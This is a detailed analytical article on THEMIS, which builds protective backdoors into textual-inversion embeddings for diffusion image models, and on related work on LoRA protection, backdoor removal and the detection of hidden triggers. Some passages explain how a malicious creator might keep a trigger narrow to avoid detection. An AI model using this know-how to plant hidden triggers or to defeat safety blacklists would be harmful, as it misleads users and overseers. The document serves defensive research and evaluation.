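1. The program sets v to its starting value. For the Eiffel Tower, the released code uses the vector for "tower".
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below β, the example is an ordinary one. Otherwise it is a backdoor example.
3. For an ordinary example, the program takes a theme image, adds noise, and picks a bland caption containing S*. With probability γ, it alters the caption by dropping some words or changing their order.
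4. For a backdoor example, it picks a blacklisted word at random, takes a target image for that word, and adds noise. It inserts the word into a caption just before S* and leaves the rest of the caption alone.
5. In either case, the denoising network estimates the noise, and the program records the error.
6. After a batch of examples, the program adds up the errors and adjusts v slightly to reduce the total.
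7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until it reaches the chosen number of adjustments.

Each example now needs one run of the denoising network, however long the blacklist is, but training covers each blacklisted word less often.

The setting β takes over the job of λ, and the exact relation is easy to work out. An example teaches the theme with probability β, and it teaches any particular blacklisted word with probability (1 − β)/N. The average error per example is therefore

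β · (utility error) + (1 − β)/N · (sum of the backdoor errors)

Dividing by β gives the original formula with λ = (1 − β)/(βN). Apart from the altered captions, the shortcut is therefore a rougher estimate of the full formula. With β at 0.5, λ is 1 for a one-word list and 0.1 for a ten-word list. Because the weight on each word falls as the list grows, a longer list doesn't outweigh the theme images as it would with a fixed λ.

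Raising β gives a better likeness and a weaker blacklist. When Wu and colleagues varied it, the likeness changed a great deal, but the blacklist's strength changed much less. They concluded that a backdoor is easy to train into a vector.

### Why the program alters only the ordinary captions

Textual inversion uses a small set of captions, and the vector may come to depend on their exact wording. Dropping and reordering words makes the captions more varied. However, every ordinary caption is paired with the same few theme images, whatever else it contains, so training favours a vector that makes the model ignore the words around S*. More varied captions strengthen this effect. Wu and colleagues found that a higher γ improved the likeness but made the pseudo-word respond less well to the rest of the prompt. They chose a γ of 0.1 for the latent diffusion model and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion.

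The same effect would do more damage in the backdoor captions. If many different captions were all paired with a teapot, the vector would learn to produce a teapot regardless of the wording. When Wu and colleagues enlarged the set of backdoor captions, the theme images got worse and arbitrary words began to trigger the backdoor. They therefore leave these captions unaltered.

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* lists both sets of captions. The backdoor set has 24, all with the blacklisted word directly before S*, such as "a photo of a dirty [blacklisted word] S*" or "a close-up photo of a [blacklisted word] S*". They all describe photographs, whereas the ordinary set also includes renderings, renditions and illustrations. Blacklisted words never appear in any other position during training, so blocking a prompt such as "S* on fire" depends on the vector having the same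 effect when the word order changes.

### The Eiffel Tower, step by step

Wu and colleagues give the example of an Eiffel Tower embedding that does not combine with "on fire". The creator needs five pictures of the tower, which Wu and colleagues collected from the web, and two of a red teapot. Training runs for 10,000 steps of ten examples each, with β set to 0.5 and γ to 0.1.

That makes 100,000 examples. About half are ordinary, so the program uses each picture of the tower about 10,000 times, with fresh noise each time. The other roughly 50,000 are backdoor examples, which pair a teapot with a caption such as "a photo of a on fire S*". The grammar is poor because the program inserts "on fire" into a ready-made caption.

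With more words on the list, they share the same 50,000 examples:

| Words on the blacklist | Backdoor examples per word | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 3 | about 16,700 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| 30 | about 1,700 | 0.03 |

With a ten-word list, training uses each word about once every two steps, or about 5,000 times in total. The full formula would have used every word with every example, which comes to 100,000 times per word over the same number of steps. Even 5,000 is a lot for a single association, though, since Gal and colleagues trained for only 5,000 steps to learn a whole new object.

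The finished embedding produces the tower for "an art work of S*" and the red teapot for "a photo of S* on fire". In Wu and colleagues' main tests, the block rarely failed. Their instructions allow 30 to 50 minutes for training, so time is hardly an obstacle for a creator with suitable graphics cards. Finding good settings is harder. Wu and colleagues say the result depends heavily on β, γ, the length of training and the number of images, and that a systematic search for the best combination takes a great deal of computation when the blacklist is long. They supply two finished embeddings with their code for this reason.

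The creator also needs the theme images, because the method trains the embedding from scratch. If a careless creator shares an embedding without a blacklist, the sharing site can't simply add one. Wu and colleagues leave that problem to future work. A site could perhaps generate pictures with the finished embedding and train on those instead of the theme images, with some loss of likeness, but they did not try this.

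### Choosing the words

The creator chooses which words THEMIS blocks. For their tests, Wu and colleagues took four headings from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E: deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. The words they tried included "on fire", "naked", "in prison" and "vomiting".

The choice of words to blacklist depends on the subject. The creator of a tower embedding will want to block fires, explosions and riots, while the creator of an embedding of a person will start with nudity. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* argues that the list need not be very long, because only a limited number of words are harmful for any one subject. I find that plausible for a building but not for a person. A fake picture of a politician can do harm by showing him asleep in parliament, shaking hands with a dictator or entering a clinic.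 Every word in those prompts is harmless in itself, and no creator could block all such words and still have a useful embedding.

A broad list also blocks innocent prompts. If "fire" is on it, someone who asks for the tower with a fire engine in front may get a teapot. Wu and colleagues observed excessive blocking but focused on prompts that get through, which they consider the greater danger. They also acknowledge that they cannot prove THEMIS prevents every unsafe picture.

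### Grouping synonyms

A downloader who gets a teapot from "fire" will try "aflame", "fiery" or "flames". The creator has to cover such synonyms, but one vector can hold few separate associations. In the 2023 version of the method, each word had its own target image, even when two words meant nearly the same thing. One test blacklisted "on fire", "burning" and "nazi", with three different targets. Some of the results were blends, such as an alarm clock and an elephant statue in the shape of a red teapot. There were too many targets to reproduce separately, so training produced something like an average of them.

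The 2025 version first groups the words whose vectors lie close together, and all the words in a group share a target image. In one test, each group had a different target. The first group contained "burning", "fire" and "fiery", the second contained words for rebellion and chaos, and the third contained "doomed", "ruined" and "catastrophic".

Sharing a target within a group saves room in the vector, which then has to encode only one association for a whole area of meaning. A synonym that the creator forgot to list can also trigger the backdoor if it is close to the group, but Wu and colleagues still advise listing as many synonyms as possible.

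If the red teapot were the target for every group, captions about fire, rebellion and ruin would all lead to the same picture, and training would again reward a vector that produces a teapot whatever the words. Separate targets avoid this because the vector must then produce different images for different groups. Blends still occurred with groups, but Wu and colleagues accept them because a misshapen clock hides a burning tower just as well as a perfect one. For long lists, they recommend giving the pseudo-word more than one vector.

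The grouping depends on a good measure of closeness. Wu and colleagues refer to the similarity of the words' embeddings in their conference slides and to the distance between them in their paper, but give no formula in either. The choice of measure matters because straight-line distance is a poor guide to meaning, as Kim and colleagues' "apple" example showed. A creator with a few dozen words can avoid the problem by checking the groups by hand.

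### Choosing the target image

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* reports that the target can be a plain picture of a logo or sign as well as an object like a teapot. This would suit a creator who wants to tell downloaders that he has blocked their prompt, since a sign is easier to understand than an unexplained teapot.

A creator who would prefer "S* on fire" to give the tower without the fire could use the theme images as targets, but this works badly. Human judges said that only 67% of the images from blacklisted prompts failed to match the prompt, compared with 100% for the plain picture. The pseudo-word also responded less well to harmless words, and the problem grew as the list got longer. As with the altered captions, the extra examples only train the vector to ignore the prompt, because the tower is the target with or without the blacklisted word.

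### Erasing concepts and cloaking photographs

Two better-known protections change the base model instead of the embedding. Concept erasure does this before the model's release, so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, such as a gun. Some methods retrain the model to steer away from the concept, some weaken the link between the word and the image, and others calculate new weights directly. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, show that the effect can wear off when someone later trains the model on something unrelated. After one common method had removed guns, they customised the model with four pictures of a dog, and their score for how often guns still appeared rose from 0.02 to 0.24. Erasure is also too broad for the problem that THEMIS addresses. Removing fire from a model stops everyone from using it to draw campfires, whereas a blacklist in an embedding affects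 only prompts that contain S*. A downloader who wants a burning tower can also use the original model, which still draws fire. *PersGuard* (2025) has the same limitation, because its protective backdoor is in the base model. The backdoor activates when somebody customises that model with protected photographs.

Cloaking acts earlier, by adding faint pixel patterns to photographs and artworks before they are posted. Glaze, a cloaking tool for artists, chooses a different artistic style and shifts the picture towards it in the features that a model extracts, while keeping the visible change below a limit that the user sets, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). The protection is stronger for some pictures than for others. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 300 artworks against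 a standard at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork received the same treatment, 18% of them fell short of the standard on one measure of style. Among the quarter that was hardest to protect, 48% did. Styborski and colleagues showed with Safe-Zone Training that a determined imitator can also undo much of the effect.

Cloaking is meant to stop anyone from training a working embedding, so on its own it doesn't help a creator who wants people to draw his subject in harmless scenes. It could still support a blacklist. THEMIS assumes that the downloader cannot train a clean embedding of his own, and this is somewhat more likely to hold if the creator trains on the original photographs but posts only cloaked copies.

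## How well does a built-in blacklist hold up?

To test THEMIS, Wu and colleagues trained embeddings with and without a blacklist and asked people to judge the pictures that forbidden prompts produced. They covered four kinds of misuse on two base models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the latent diffusion model that Gal and colleagues used.

The judges were 100 people aged 21 to 30, 69 of them men. For each picture they answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether it represented "a photo of * on fire". Wu and colleagues did not tell the judges the study was about protection, and added pictures from harmless prompts to hide its purpose. The protection success rate is the share of pictures that the judges said did not match the forbidden prompt.

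| Misuse | Base model | Success rate, ordinary | Success rate, protected | Likeness, ordinary | Likeness, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Latent diffusion | 3% | 99% | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Deception | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 25% | 98% | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| Sexual material | Latent diffusion | 8% | 100% | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| Sexual material | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47% | 97% | 0.850 | 0.796 |
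| Illegal activity | Latent diffusion | 23% | 100% | 0.701 | 0.678 |
| Illegal activity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33% | 95% | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Shocking content | Latent diffusion | 2% | 100% | 0.707 | 0.666 |
| Shocking content | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14% | 100% | 0.822 | 0.811 |

The likeness columns give the CLIP similarity between the theme images and pictures from harmless prompts.

Protected embeddings scored between 95% and 100%, and ordinary ones between 2% and 47%. CLIP similarity, which doesn't depend on the judges, suggests that the backdoor caused most of the difference. The similarity between the pictures from forbidden prompts and the target image, such as the teapot, was between 0.68 and 0.75 with protected embeddings and between 0.49 and 0.56 with ordinary ones.

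*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, the earlier version of the paper, reports most of the latent-diffusion figures as results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The later latent-diffusion label is probably right, because the earlier version describes a vector of 1,280 numbers, which fits the latent diffusion model but not Stable Diffusion 1.4. If so, the main results cover only one version of Stable Diffusion. None of the tests used Stable Diffusion XL.

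### Why an ordinary embedding can score 47%

Any picture that doesn't match the forbidden prompt counts as a success. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the prompt "a photo of a naked *" produces five pictures of a red teapot, two of a clothed person and one of a naked person. The score is seven out of eight, although the backdoor produced only the five teapots. Wu and colleagues count the clothed people as successes because those pictures do no harm.

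An ordinary embedding therefore scores whenever the base model fails to follow the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, that happened in 47% of the pictures for the sexual prompts. Wu and colleagues don't explain the figure. The base model may be poor at drawing nudes, and the embedding may have crowded out the other words in the prompt, as Kim and colleagues found learned vectors often do. Crowding out could also explain why ordinary embeddings scored higher on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on the latent diffusion model in all four cases. Their likeness scores were also higher on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a closer likeness tends to come with a weaker response to the rest of the prompt.

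A high protection success rate means little unless the embedding still responds to harmless words, because an embedding that ignored every prompt would score 100%.

The blacklist's successes are harder to interpret than its failures because they are measured per picture. For sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the blacklist cut the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 53% to 3%. For deception on the latent diffusion model, it cut the share from 97% to 1%. These are large reductions, but a false news story needs only one picture, and a downloader with their own computer can make as many as they like. If 5% of pictures get through and each one is an independent draw, the chance of at least one forbidden picture in a batch of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 3%, the chance is 46%.

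The judges also disagreed with one another. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the judges give the same answers and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the average observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For protected embeddings, kappa ranged from 0.45 to 1. In the sexual-material test on the latent diffusion model, it was 0.48, even though the protection success rate was 100%. The judges would have agreed completely if they had all rejected every picture, so the 100% must come from rounding or some kind of majority vote. Wu and colleagues don't describe how they combined the judges' answers.

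They consider low agreement a good sign for a protected embedding, because it means many judges see nothing wrong even in the doubtful pictures. But the person in the picture may care more about the judges who object. In the sexual-material test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a considerable number of judges thought six pictures showed forbidden content. An average of 97% can hide this, because if there were 100 pictures and half the judges objected to each of the six, the average would still be 97%.

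### What harmless prompts lose

Adding a blacklist reduced the likeness in six of the eight comparisons and raised it in two. On the latent diffusion model, the drops were between 0.02 and 0.04, well within the spread of the individual scores. The largest drop, from 0.850 to 0.796, was in the sexual-material test on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The spread there was only about 0.012, so the drop is unlikely to be noise.

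Pictures made with the embeddings still reflected the harmless words in their prompts. Wu and colleagues measured this with the CLIP similarity between each picture and its prompt, leaving out S*. The largest fall was from 0.279 to 0.269, and in two comparisons the score rose slightly. The blacklist's high success rates therefore did not come from making the embedding override all the other words in the prompt.

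Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of performance to over-blocking, where the embedding refuses prompts it should allow. This doesn't fit the largest loss very well. If harmless prompts had often produced teapots, the pictures' similarity to those prompts would also have fallen, but in that test it rose from 0.279 to 0.280. A slightly worse likeness in most pictures would explain both numbers better.

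The published results don't include how many harmless prompts the blacklist blocks, which would matter a great deal to an honest downloader. The average scores come from general prompts such as "a S* themed artwork" and "S* wearing sunglasses", most of which are far from the blacklisted words. The harmless prompts most at risk of being blocked are those close to a blacklisted word, such as "S* with fireworks" when "fire" is on the list. Estimating over-blocking would require testing a set of these prompts and counting how many are blocked.

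Wu and colleagues expect a more precise blacklist to reduce the over-blocking. For future work, they suggest letting the creator forbid a whole area of meaning, such as sexually explicit language, without listing every word. This could make over-blocking worse, because the boundaries of such an area are vague.

### Word order, synonyms and misspellings

During training, the blacklisted word always comes directly before S*. A downloader can put it anywhere, so Wu and colleagues tested the Eiffel Tower embedding with other word orders.

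| Prompt | Protection success rate |
|---|---|
| a depiction of a S* on fire | 100% |
| on fire, a photo of a S* | 100% |
| an on fire rendition of a S* | 100% |
| Fire, S* | 99.5% |
| a depiction of on fire a S* | 99% |

The block worked wherever the forbidden words appeared in the prompt, and "fire" alone triggered it, even though the blacklisted phrase was "on fire". This is probably because the text encoder mixes the words of a prompt regardless of their position. But all five prompts are short, and nobody has reported how well the block works when the forbidden word is one detail in a paragraph-long description.

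Wu and colleagues blacklisted a single word and then tested synonyms for it. They ran a prompt containing each synonym through the text encoder and measured its cosine similarity to the prompt with the blacklisted word. The similarities ranged from about 0.66 to 0.76. The protection success rate rose with similarity, from somewhere in the high eighties towards 100%.

Some synonyms blocked the forbidden content without producing the target image. Wu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor also weakens the pseudo-word's ability to combine with any word close to the blacklisted one. This helps against synonyms the creator forgot, but it probably causes over-blocking too, since "fireworks" may be as close to "fire" as some synonyms are.

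Misspellings gave similar results. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with only the correct spellings blacklisted, eight misspellings of "fire", "naked", "jail" and "prison" scored between 89% and 95%. Wu and colleagues also put this down to closeness, because the misspelled words had a similarity of around 0.9 to the originals. The misspellings scored slightly lower than the correct spellings, so a creator has some reason to blacklist common misspellings too.

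Wu and colleagues also argue that a phrase roundabout enough to escape the blacklist will rarely produce a harmful picture. Their synonym test only partly supports this, because pictures matched the prompt more often when its words were further from the blacklisted one. The argument is weakest for harmful scenes that can be described entirely in ordinary words, such as a politician asleep in parliament, because the downloader doesn't need a roundabout phrase.

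### How many words fit

One embedding can block several groups of words at once. In the test with three groups, the protection success rate was 96% for words about fire, 94% for rebellion and 100% for ruin.

In a larger experiment on the latent diffusion model, Wu and colleagues blacklisted up to eight groups of 8 to 15 synonyms, or roughly 64 to 120 words. The protection success rate stayed at about 94% or above, but the likeness to the theme images declined as they added groups. Long lists therefore harm honest downloaders more than they hinder misuse.

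They attribute this to the vector's limited capacity, which also produced the teapot-shaped alarm clock. Blending does no harm when it affects the target, but it makes the embedding less useful when it affects the subject, which is what people downloaded it for.

Wu and colleagues found that giving the pseudo-word two or three vectors improved the likeness and left more room for the blacklist, and their conference slides report stronger overall performance with more vectors. For ordinary embeddings, Gal and colleagues found that extra vectors brought no clear gain in likeness and made editability worse. The likeness results may be compatible, since a protected embedding has many things to learn and an ordinary one has only one. But Wu and colleagues found little effect on editability, and that disagreement remains unexplained. A creator with a long blacklist should therefore try harmless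 prompts on the finished embedding before publishing it.

### Tampering with the file or the words

Wu and colleagues counted an attack on the blacklist as successful only if it brought back the forbidden content and left normal use intact. They found no attack that met both conditions.

Altering the embedding did little to weaken the blacklist. Removing part of an embedding with several vectors left the protection success rate between 91% and 99%, and badly damaged the likeness. With added noise, the rate was about 93% at its lowest. Further training on the embedding's own harmless pictures also had little effect on the block.

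There is less evidence that the blacklist withstands an attack that alters the blacklisted word's vector. Wu and colleagues describe the protection success rate as high throughout but give no minimum, and their chart's scale runs from 60% to 100%, so this test can't support a general claim that protection stayed above 90%. They argue that large alterations are useless to the attacker anyway, because the word loses its original meaning.

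Wu and colleagues also tried three kinds of substitute for the blacklisted word. One kind still triggered the backdoor. The other two produced the forbidden content but lost the personalised subject, for example showing a fire without the Eiffel Tower. They report CLIP scores for these tests but no protection success rates.

The evidence that the substitutes lose the subject is weaker than the work suggests. Similarity to the theme images was 0.62 with the original word, apparently in an unprotected embedding, and 0.57 and 0.52 with the two substitutes. The difference between 0.62 and 0.57 is smaller than the spread of the scores, so the conclusion depends largely on the sample pictures. The two versions of the work also give different figures for one substitute's similarity to the forbidden prompt. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* gives 0.200, which would mean that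 the substitute mostly failed to produce the forbidden content. The 2025 paper gives 0.270, which would mean that it succeeded, and repeats the other figures unchanged, so one of the two is presumably a misprint.

Changing the base model didn't remove the block either. On a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 with extra training on explicit images, the protected embedding scored 96% and an ordinary one 1%. On Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training on pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney, the scores were 98% and 3%. This matters because a creator can't control which model a downloader uses. Wu and colleagues explain the first result by saying that the extra training left the text encoder largely unchanged, so the blacklisted words still had the same effect. A model with a heavily altered encoder might behave differently.

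### Training a new embedding instead

All of these tests assume that the downloader cannot train his own embedding. Wu and colleagues reason that if he could, he would not need to download one. But people also download embeddings to save time, and someone whose download blocks a prompt has a reason to train his own.

The assumption fails for heads of state, film stars and anyone else who is widely photographed, since training takes only a few pictures and less than an hour. For these subjects, a blacklist stops only people who lack the skill, equipment or motivation to do the training.

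The assumption may fail even for a private person with few pictures online, because a protected embedding still produces pictures of its subject in harmless scenes, and these can serve as training images. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAShield*, a method for protecting LoRA files, concede that a strong adversary could train a new LoRA on pictures generated with the protected one. The same objection applies to embeddings. The further-training test on THEMIS doesn't answer it, because training began with the protected vector. Wu and colleagues suggest that this vector hardly moved because it already fitted the pictures. A new vector would start without the block, and they report no test of one. A copy made this way would probably lose some detail, but nobody has measured how much.

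A downloader can also make a harmless picture of the tower and add the flames in an image editor. No restriction on prompts can prevent that, and it requires no training.

Wu and colleagues claim only that THEMIS makes unsafe pictures significantly harder to produce. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that their own method makes casual or large-scale misuse impractical by raising the effort it takes. This is a reasonable aim, since many people who type a cruel prompt on impulse will probably give up when they get an unrelated picture, such as a teapot. Neither group recruited people to try to get round the protection, so their papers don't show how many would give up.

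### Files without a blacklist

An unprotected copy also defeats the blacklist. If a creator publishes an ordinary embedding and replaces it with a protected one a month later, anyone who kept the first file can keep using it. Another creator may also have published an unprotected embedding of the same subject. For LoRAs, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has neither the training images nor the unprotected LoRA. A creator who wants a blacklist therefore needs to add it before the first release.

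A sharing site usually can't use THEMIS on the embeddings it already hosts, because it lacks the theme images. Wu and colleagues point out that uploaders may not realise the legal trouble they could face, and they want a method that lets sites add the protection without the images.

LoRAShield does this for LoRA files. Chen and colleagues edit the LoRA's corrections to the attention layers so that a forbidden concept has the effect of harmless text. In simplified form, they minimise

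E Σ_l ‖f_l(c_bad; W + αΔŴ) − f_l(c_safe; W + αΔW)‖² + η‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- c_bad is the encoded text of the forbidden concept, and c_safe is the harmless text that replaces it.
- W is the base model's weights, ΔW is the LoRA's original correction, and ΔŴ is the edited one.
- f_l is the output of attention layer l for a given text and set of weights, and Σ_l adds up the differences over the layers.
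- α sets the strength of the LoRA, and η sets how much the second term counts.

The first term makes the edited LoRA treat the forbidden text like the harmless text. The second keeps the edited file close to the original to preserve its subject or style. Neither term uses images, so a site can run the procedure without the creator's photographs. A language model supplies five synonyms for the forbidden concept and, as the harmless text, words with the opposite meaning. The program also makes the edit robust to small changes in the weights, to cover wordings missing from the list.

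Editing one LoRA takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory. Chen and colleagues tested nudity as the forbidden concept, with two style LoRAs on three base models. An automatic detector scored the original LoRAs between 0.28 and 0.74 for nudity, and the edited ones between 0.02 and 0.13. When the researchers combined an edited LoRA with each of five others from Civitai, the score stayed at 0.08 or below. They found that the detector had wrongly flagged many of the edited LoRA's pictures as nude, so the true rates may be lower.

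The procedure doesn't carry over directly to an embedding, which has no weight corrections to edit. An equivalent method would have to adjust the vector so that the encoded prompt is harmless whenever a forbidden word appears near S*. It would also have to preserve the subject without any pictures to compare against, in a vector whose capacity is already limited. That may be possible, but no such method appears to have been published by December 2026.

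No one appears to have independently replicated THEMIS or published an attack on it, so almost everything known about its strength comes from its inventors. Some later research is indirectly relevant. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, found that tests with standard prompts often understate the risks from learned embeddings and disguised prompts. Wu and colleagues used a few standard, grammatical patterns for the prompts behind their main results, so the rates they report may be higher than a determined downloader would encounter.

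Methods for removing malicious backdoors could also threaten protective ones. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repaired models after five kinds of backdoor attack and made an average of 98.5% of triggered prompts ineffective, with only a mild loss of picture quality. Their repair doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or depend on why the backdoor was planted. It retrains the base model, and no one has tested whether it would remove an embedding's blacklist without spoiling the likeness.

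## Can testing reveal what an embedding hides?

Anyone inspecting an embedding knows the word that activates it, an advantage that inspectors of LoRAs often lack. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, looked at the descriptions of about 100,000 LoRAs on Civitai and found that most did not name the words that activate them. Typing an embedding's pseudo-word is usually enough to expose a false label or added content, but exposing conditional behaviour also requires the right second word.

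### Looking up the nearest words

The test that takes the least computation uses no pictures. It compares the embedding's vector with every vector in the dictionary and lists the closest words. As Kim and colleagues showed, it has to compare directions and ignore lengths, and even then training may have turned the vector away from related words. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same two problems. Its learned vectors were on average more than 50 times as long as the vectors of ordinary descriptive words and pointed in a clearly different direction.

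The list can still give a hint. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) examined vectors trained for language models, which also take in words as rows of numbers. The five dictionary words nearest to a learned vector usually had closely related meanings, while those nearest to a random vector did not. But if training had started from the vector of a particular word, that word often remained among the nearest words. This could mislead an inspector, because the embedding's creator chooses the starting word. A creator could start from "teapot", train on something else, and perhaps leave "teapot" at the top of the list.

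The dictionary word nearest to an embedding is only a hint and can't show that a file is safe. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proves, for language models, that each dictionary word is surrounded by a region of infinitely many points closer to it than to any other word. The model computes with a vector's exact numbers, not its nearest word, so two vectors in the "teapot" region can have quite different effects.

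If an embedding's neighbours all concern some other subject, there is therefore reason to suspect a false label, but a list that fits the description proves little. The test is even weaker for conditional behaviour. An embedding that produces the Eiffel Tower, but a teapot when used beside "burning", has to encode both objects, yet neither has to appear among its neighbours. The file also doesn't name the trigger word, because "burning" has its own row in the dictionary.

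Comparing the vector with other embeddings may work better than comparing it with words. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Malicious Concepts without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)*, built a program called Concept QuickLook to do this. They designed it for single embedding files, so that a sharing site could check uploads without making any pictures. They define two scores:

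MPS(e) = max over p of cos(e, p)

EDS(e, y) = √((e − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (e − μ_y))

Here e is the uploaded vector. The first score is its highest cosine similarity to any p in a collection of known harmful embeddings, such as sexual or violent ones, so a high score suggests harmful content. The second score measures how far e lies from μ_y, the average of honest embeddings in the class y that the creator claims, such as animals. Σ_y describes how much those embeddings vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for less in directions where they vary a lot. A high second score suggests that the label is false.

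Xu and colleagues trained and tested the program on 800 files, 500 from sharing sites and 300 they trained themselves. These are too few to calculate the second score as written, because for a vector of 768 numbers, Σ_y has an inverse only if the class has at least 769 examples, and the 800 files are divided among many classes. A site would have to simplify Σ_y or collect far more files. About 120 of the 800 files were harmful. The researchers trained 80 of these themselves, partly on collections of gory pictures, so the program may recognise gore better than other harmful content.

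The program also assigns each file to a broad class, such as people or animals, and compares the class with the description. This could catch a dog labelled as a car, but it would miss a stranger's face labelled as someone else's. For well-known people, the program can measure the embedding's distance from others already confirmed as genuine. Xu and colleagues' program judges the vector independently of any prompt, so it isn't designed to detect conditional behaviour.

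### Making sample pictures

Generating pictures is slower, but it tests what the downloader will see. In the fuller-prompt test by Lin and colleagues, mislabelled embeddings produced the hidden object in 76% of pictures. If pictures are independent, the hidden object will be missing from two in a row about 6% of the time, and from four in a row about 0.3% of the time. A few pictures are therefore enough to expose most false labels, if the inspector can recognise the subject.

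A site with thousands of uploads needs a program to look at the pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, published a detector that needs only prompts and pictures, and no access to the model's weights. It works in two stages:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the result several times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. It then notes any object that is in the picture but not the prompt, or in the prompt but not the picture.
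2. The program removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures. For each suspicious object, it asks the vision-language model whether the picture contains it, and averages the model's confidence over the five. An average above 0.999 counts as a backdoor.

The second stage exists because image models often add things nobody asked for. A tree may appear behind a dog in one picture but not in the next, whereas a backdoor tends to add the same thing every time. When Li and colleagues left this stage out, the detector wrongly flagged 93% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 15% when they included it. Separate questions cover pasted-in patches and style changes.

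The tests included the textual-inversion version of Huang and colleagues' attack, with "[V]" as the trigger. About half the prompts contained the trigger. Li and colleagues compared their detector with a much simpler one, which flags a picture if its CLIP similarity to the prompt is too low.

| Hidden change | Detector | Triggered prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog becomes cat | BlackMirror | 95.7% | 0% |
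| Dog becomes cat | CLIP similarity | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| Backpack becomes clock | BlackMirror | 90.0% | 13.3% |
| Backpack becomes clock | CLIP similarity | 100% | 12.0% |

BlackMirror did much better on the first change, but the simple detector did slightly better on the second, probably because this attack disturbs the whole picture. Similarity between prompt and picture fell from 0.316 to 0.213 when the trigger was present, a far larger drop than for most of the other attacks. The figures are also less exact than they look, since they are consistent with a test of as few as 50 prompts. In that case, the 0% would mean no false alarms among 27 harmless prompts, and the true false-alarm rate could still be around 10%.

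Li and colleagues tested their detector, BlackMirror, on prompts that already contained the trigger, not on a lone embedding file. An inspector could check such a file with little change to the method, since he knows the pseudo-word. He would have to tell the program what S* is supposed to mean, because the language model can't work out that "S*" means a teapot. BlackMirror should then be able to catch a false label, and it seems well suited to detecting added content, such as a logo on every teapot.

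The false-alarm rate for harmless embeddings could be much higher than the table suggests. The harmless prompts in the test did not contain "[V]", so they never used a learned vector. Kim and colleagues found that harmless embeddings often cause the model to neglect other words in the prompt, and BlackMirror counts an object that is missing every time as evidence of a backdoor. A harmless dog embedding might fail the test if the Santa hat is repeatedly missing from its images. An inspector could reduce this problem by running the same prompts with a trusted embedding and comparing the results.

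Removing correctly drawn objects from the prompts could also cause the detector to miss a backdoor. Li and colleagues assume that such objects have nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose that the word "umbrella" makes the embedding add a logo to a picture that still contains the umbrella. The program may then delete "umbrella" from some of the new prompts, so the logo disappears from those pictures, the average falls below 0.999, and the detector passes the file.

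### Trying many other words

To find conditional behaviour, the inspector has to pair the pseudo-word with other words and check each result. Suppose one of 20,000 words is the trigger and he has time to test 500 chosen at random. His chance of including the trigger is 500/20,000, or 2.5%. To have a 50% chance, he would have to test 10,000 words.

The odds improve if related words also set off the backdoor. If k of the N words do so and the inspector tests n, the chance that he hits at least one is approximately

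P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

| Words that set off the backdoor | Chance of hitting one with 500 random words | Random words needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 19,000 |
| 5 | 12% | about 9,000 |
| 10 | 22% | about 5,200 |
| 20 | 40% | about 2,800 |
| 50 | 72% | about 1,200 |

These figures assume the backdoor works every time. If it works in 90% of pictures and the inspector makes one picture per word, his chance of finding a single trigger falls from 2.5% to 2.25%.

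Words related to a trigger often set off the backdoor too. In tests of backdoored LoRAs, *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) found that most words near the trigger in the text encoder's space also activated the hidden behaviour, as did most fragments of longer triggers. Synonyms of a blacklisted word also set off the protective backdoors in THEMIS.

But it would be risky to count on this with a malicious embedding. A broad trigger suits a creator who is blocking misuse, but one who wants to avoid detection would prefer a narrow trigger. He could try to get one by adding training examples that pair captions containing related words with the theme images. Nobody appears to have tested how narrow an embedding's trigger can be.

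Testing sensitive words first works well for finding protective backdoors, because their triggers are words such as "naked", "on fire" and "prison". A list of 500 such words would probably include at least one trigger from most blacklists. It would also expose a malicious embedding that makes sexual or violent prompts worse. But it does little against a creator who wants to surprise ordinary users, since he will choose a word such as "birthday" or "beach". To find his trigger, the inspector should start with the words people type most often.

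Individual downloaders can test an embedding more easily than sites can, because they need to test only the words they plan to use. This advantage is smaller for a company that lets the public write prompts, since an outsider who knows the trigger could type it.

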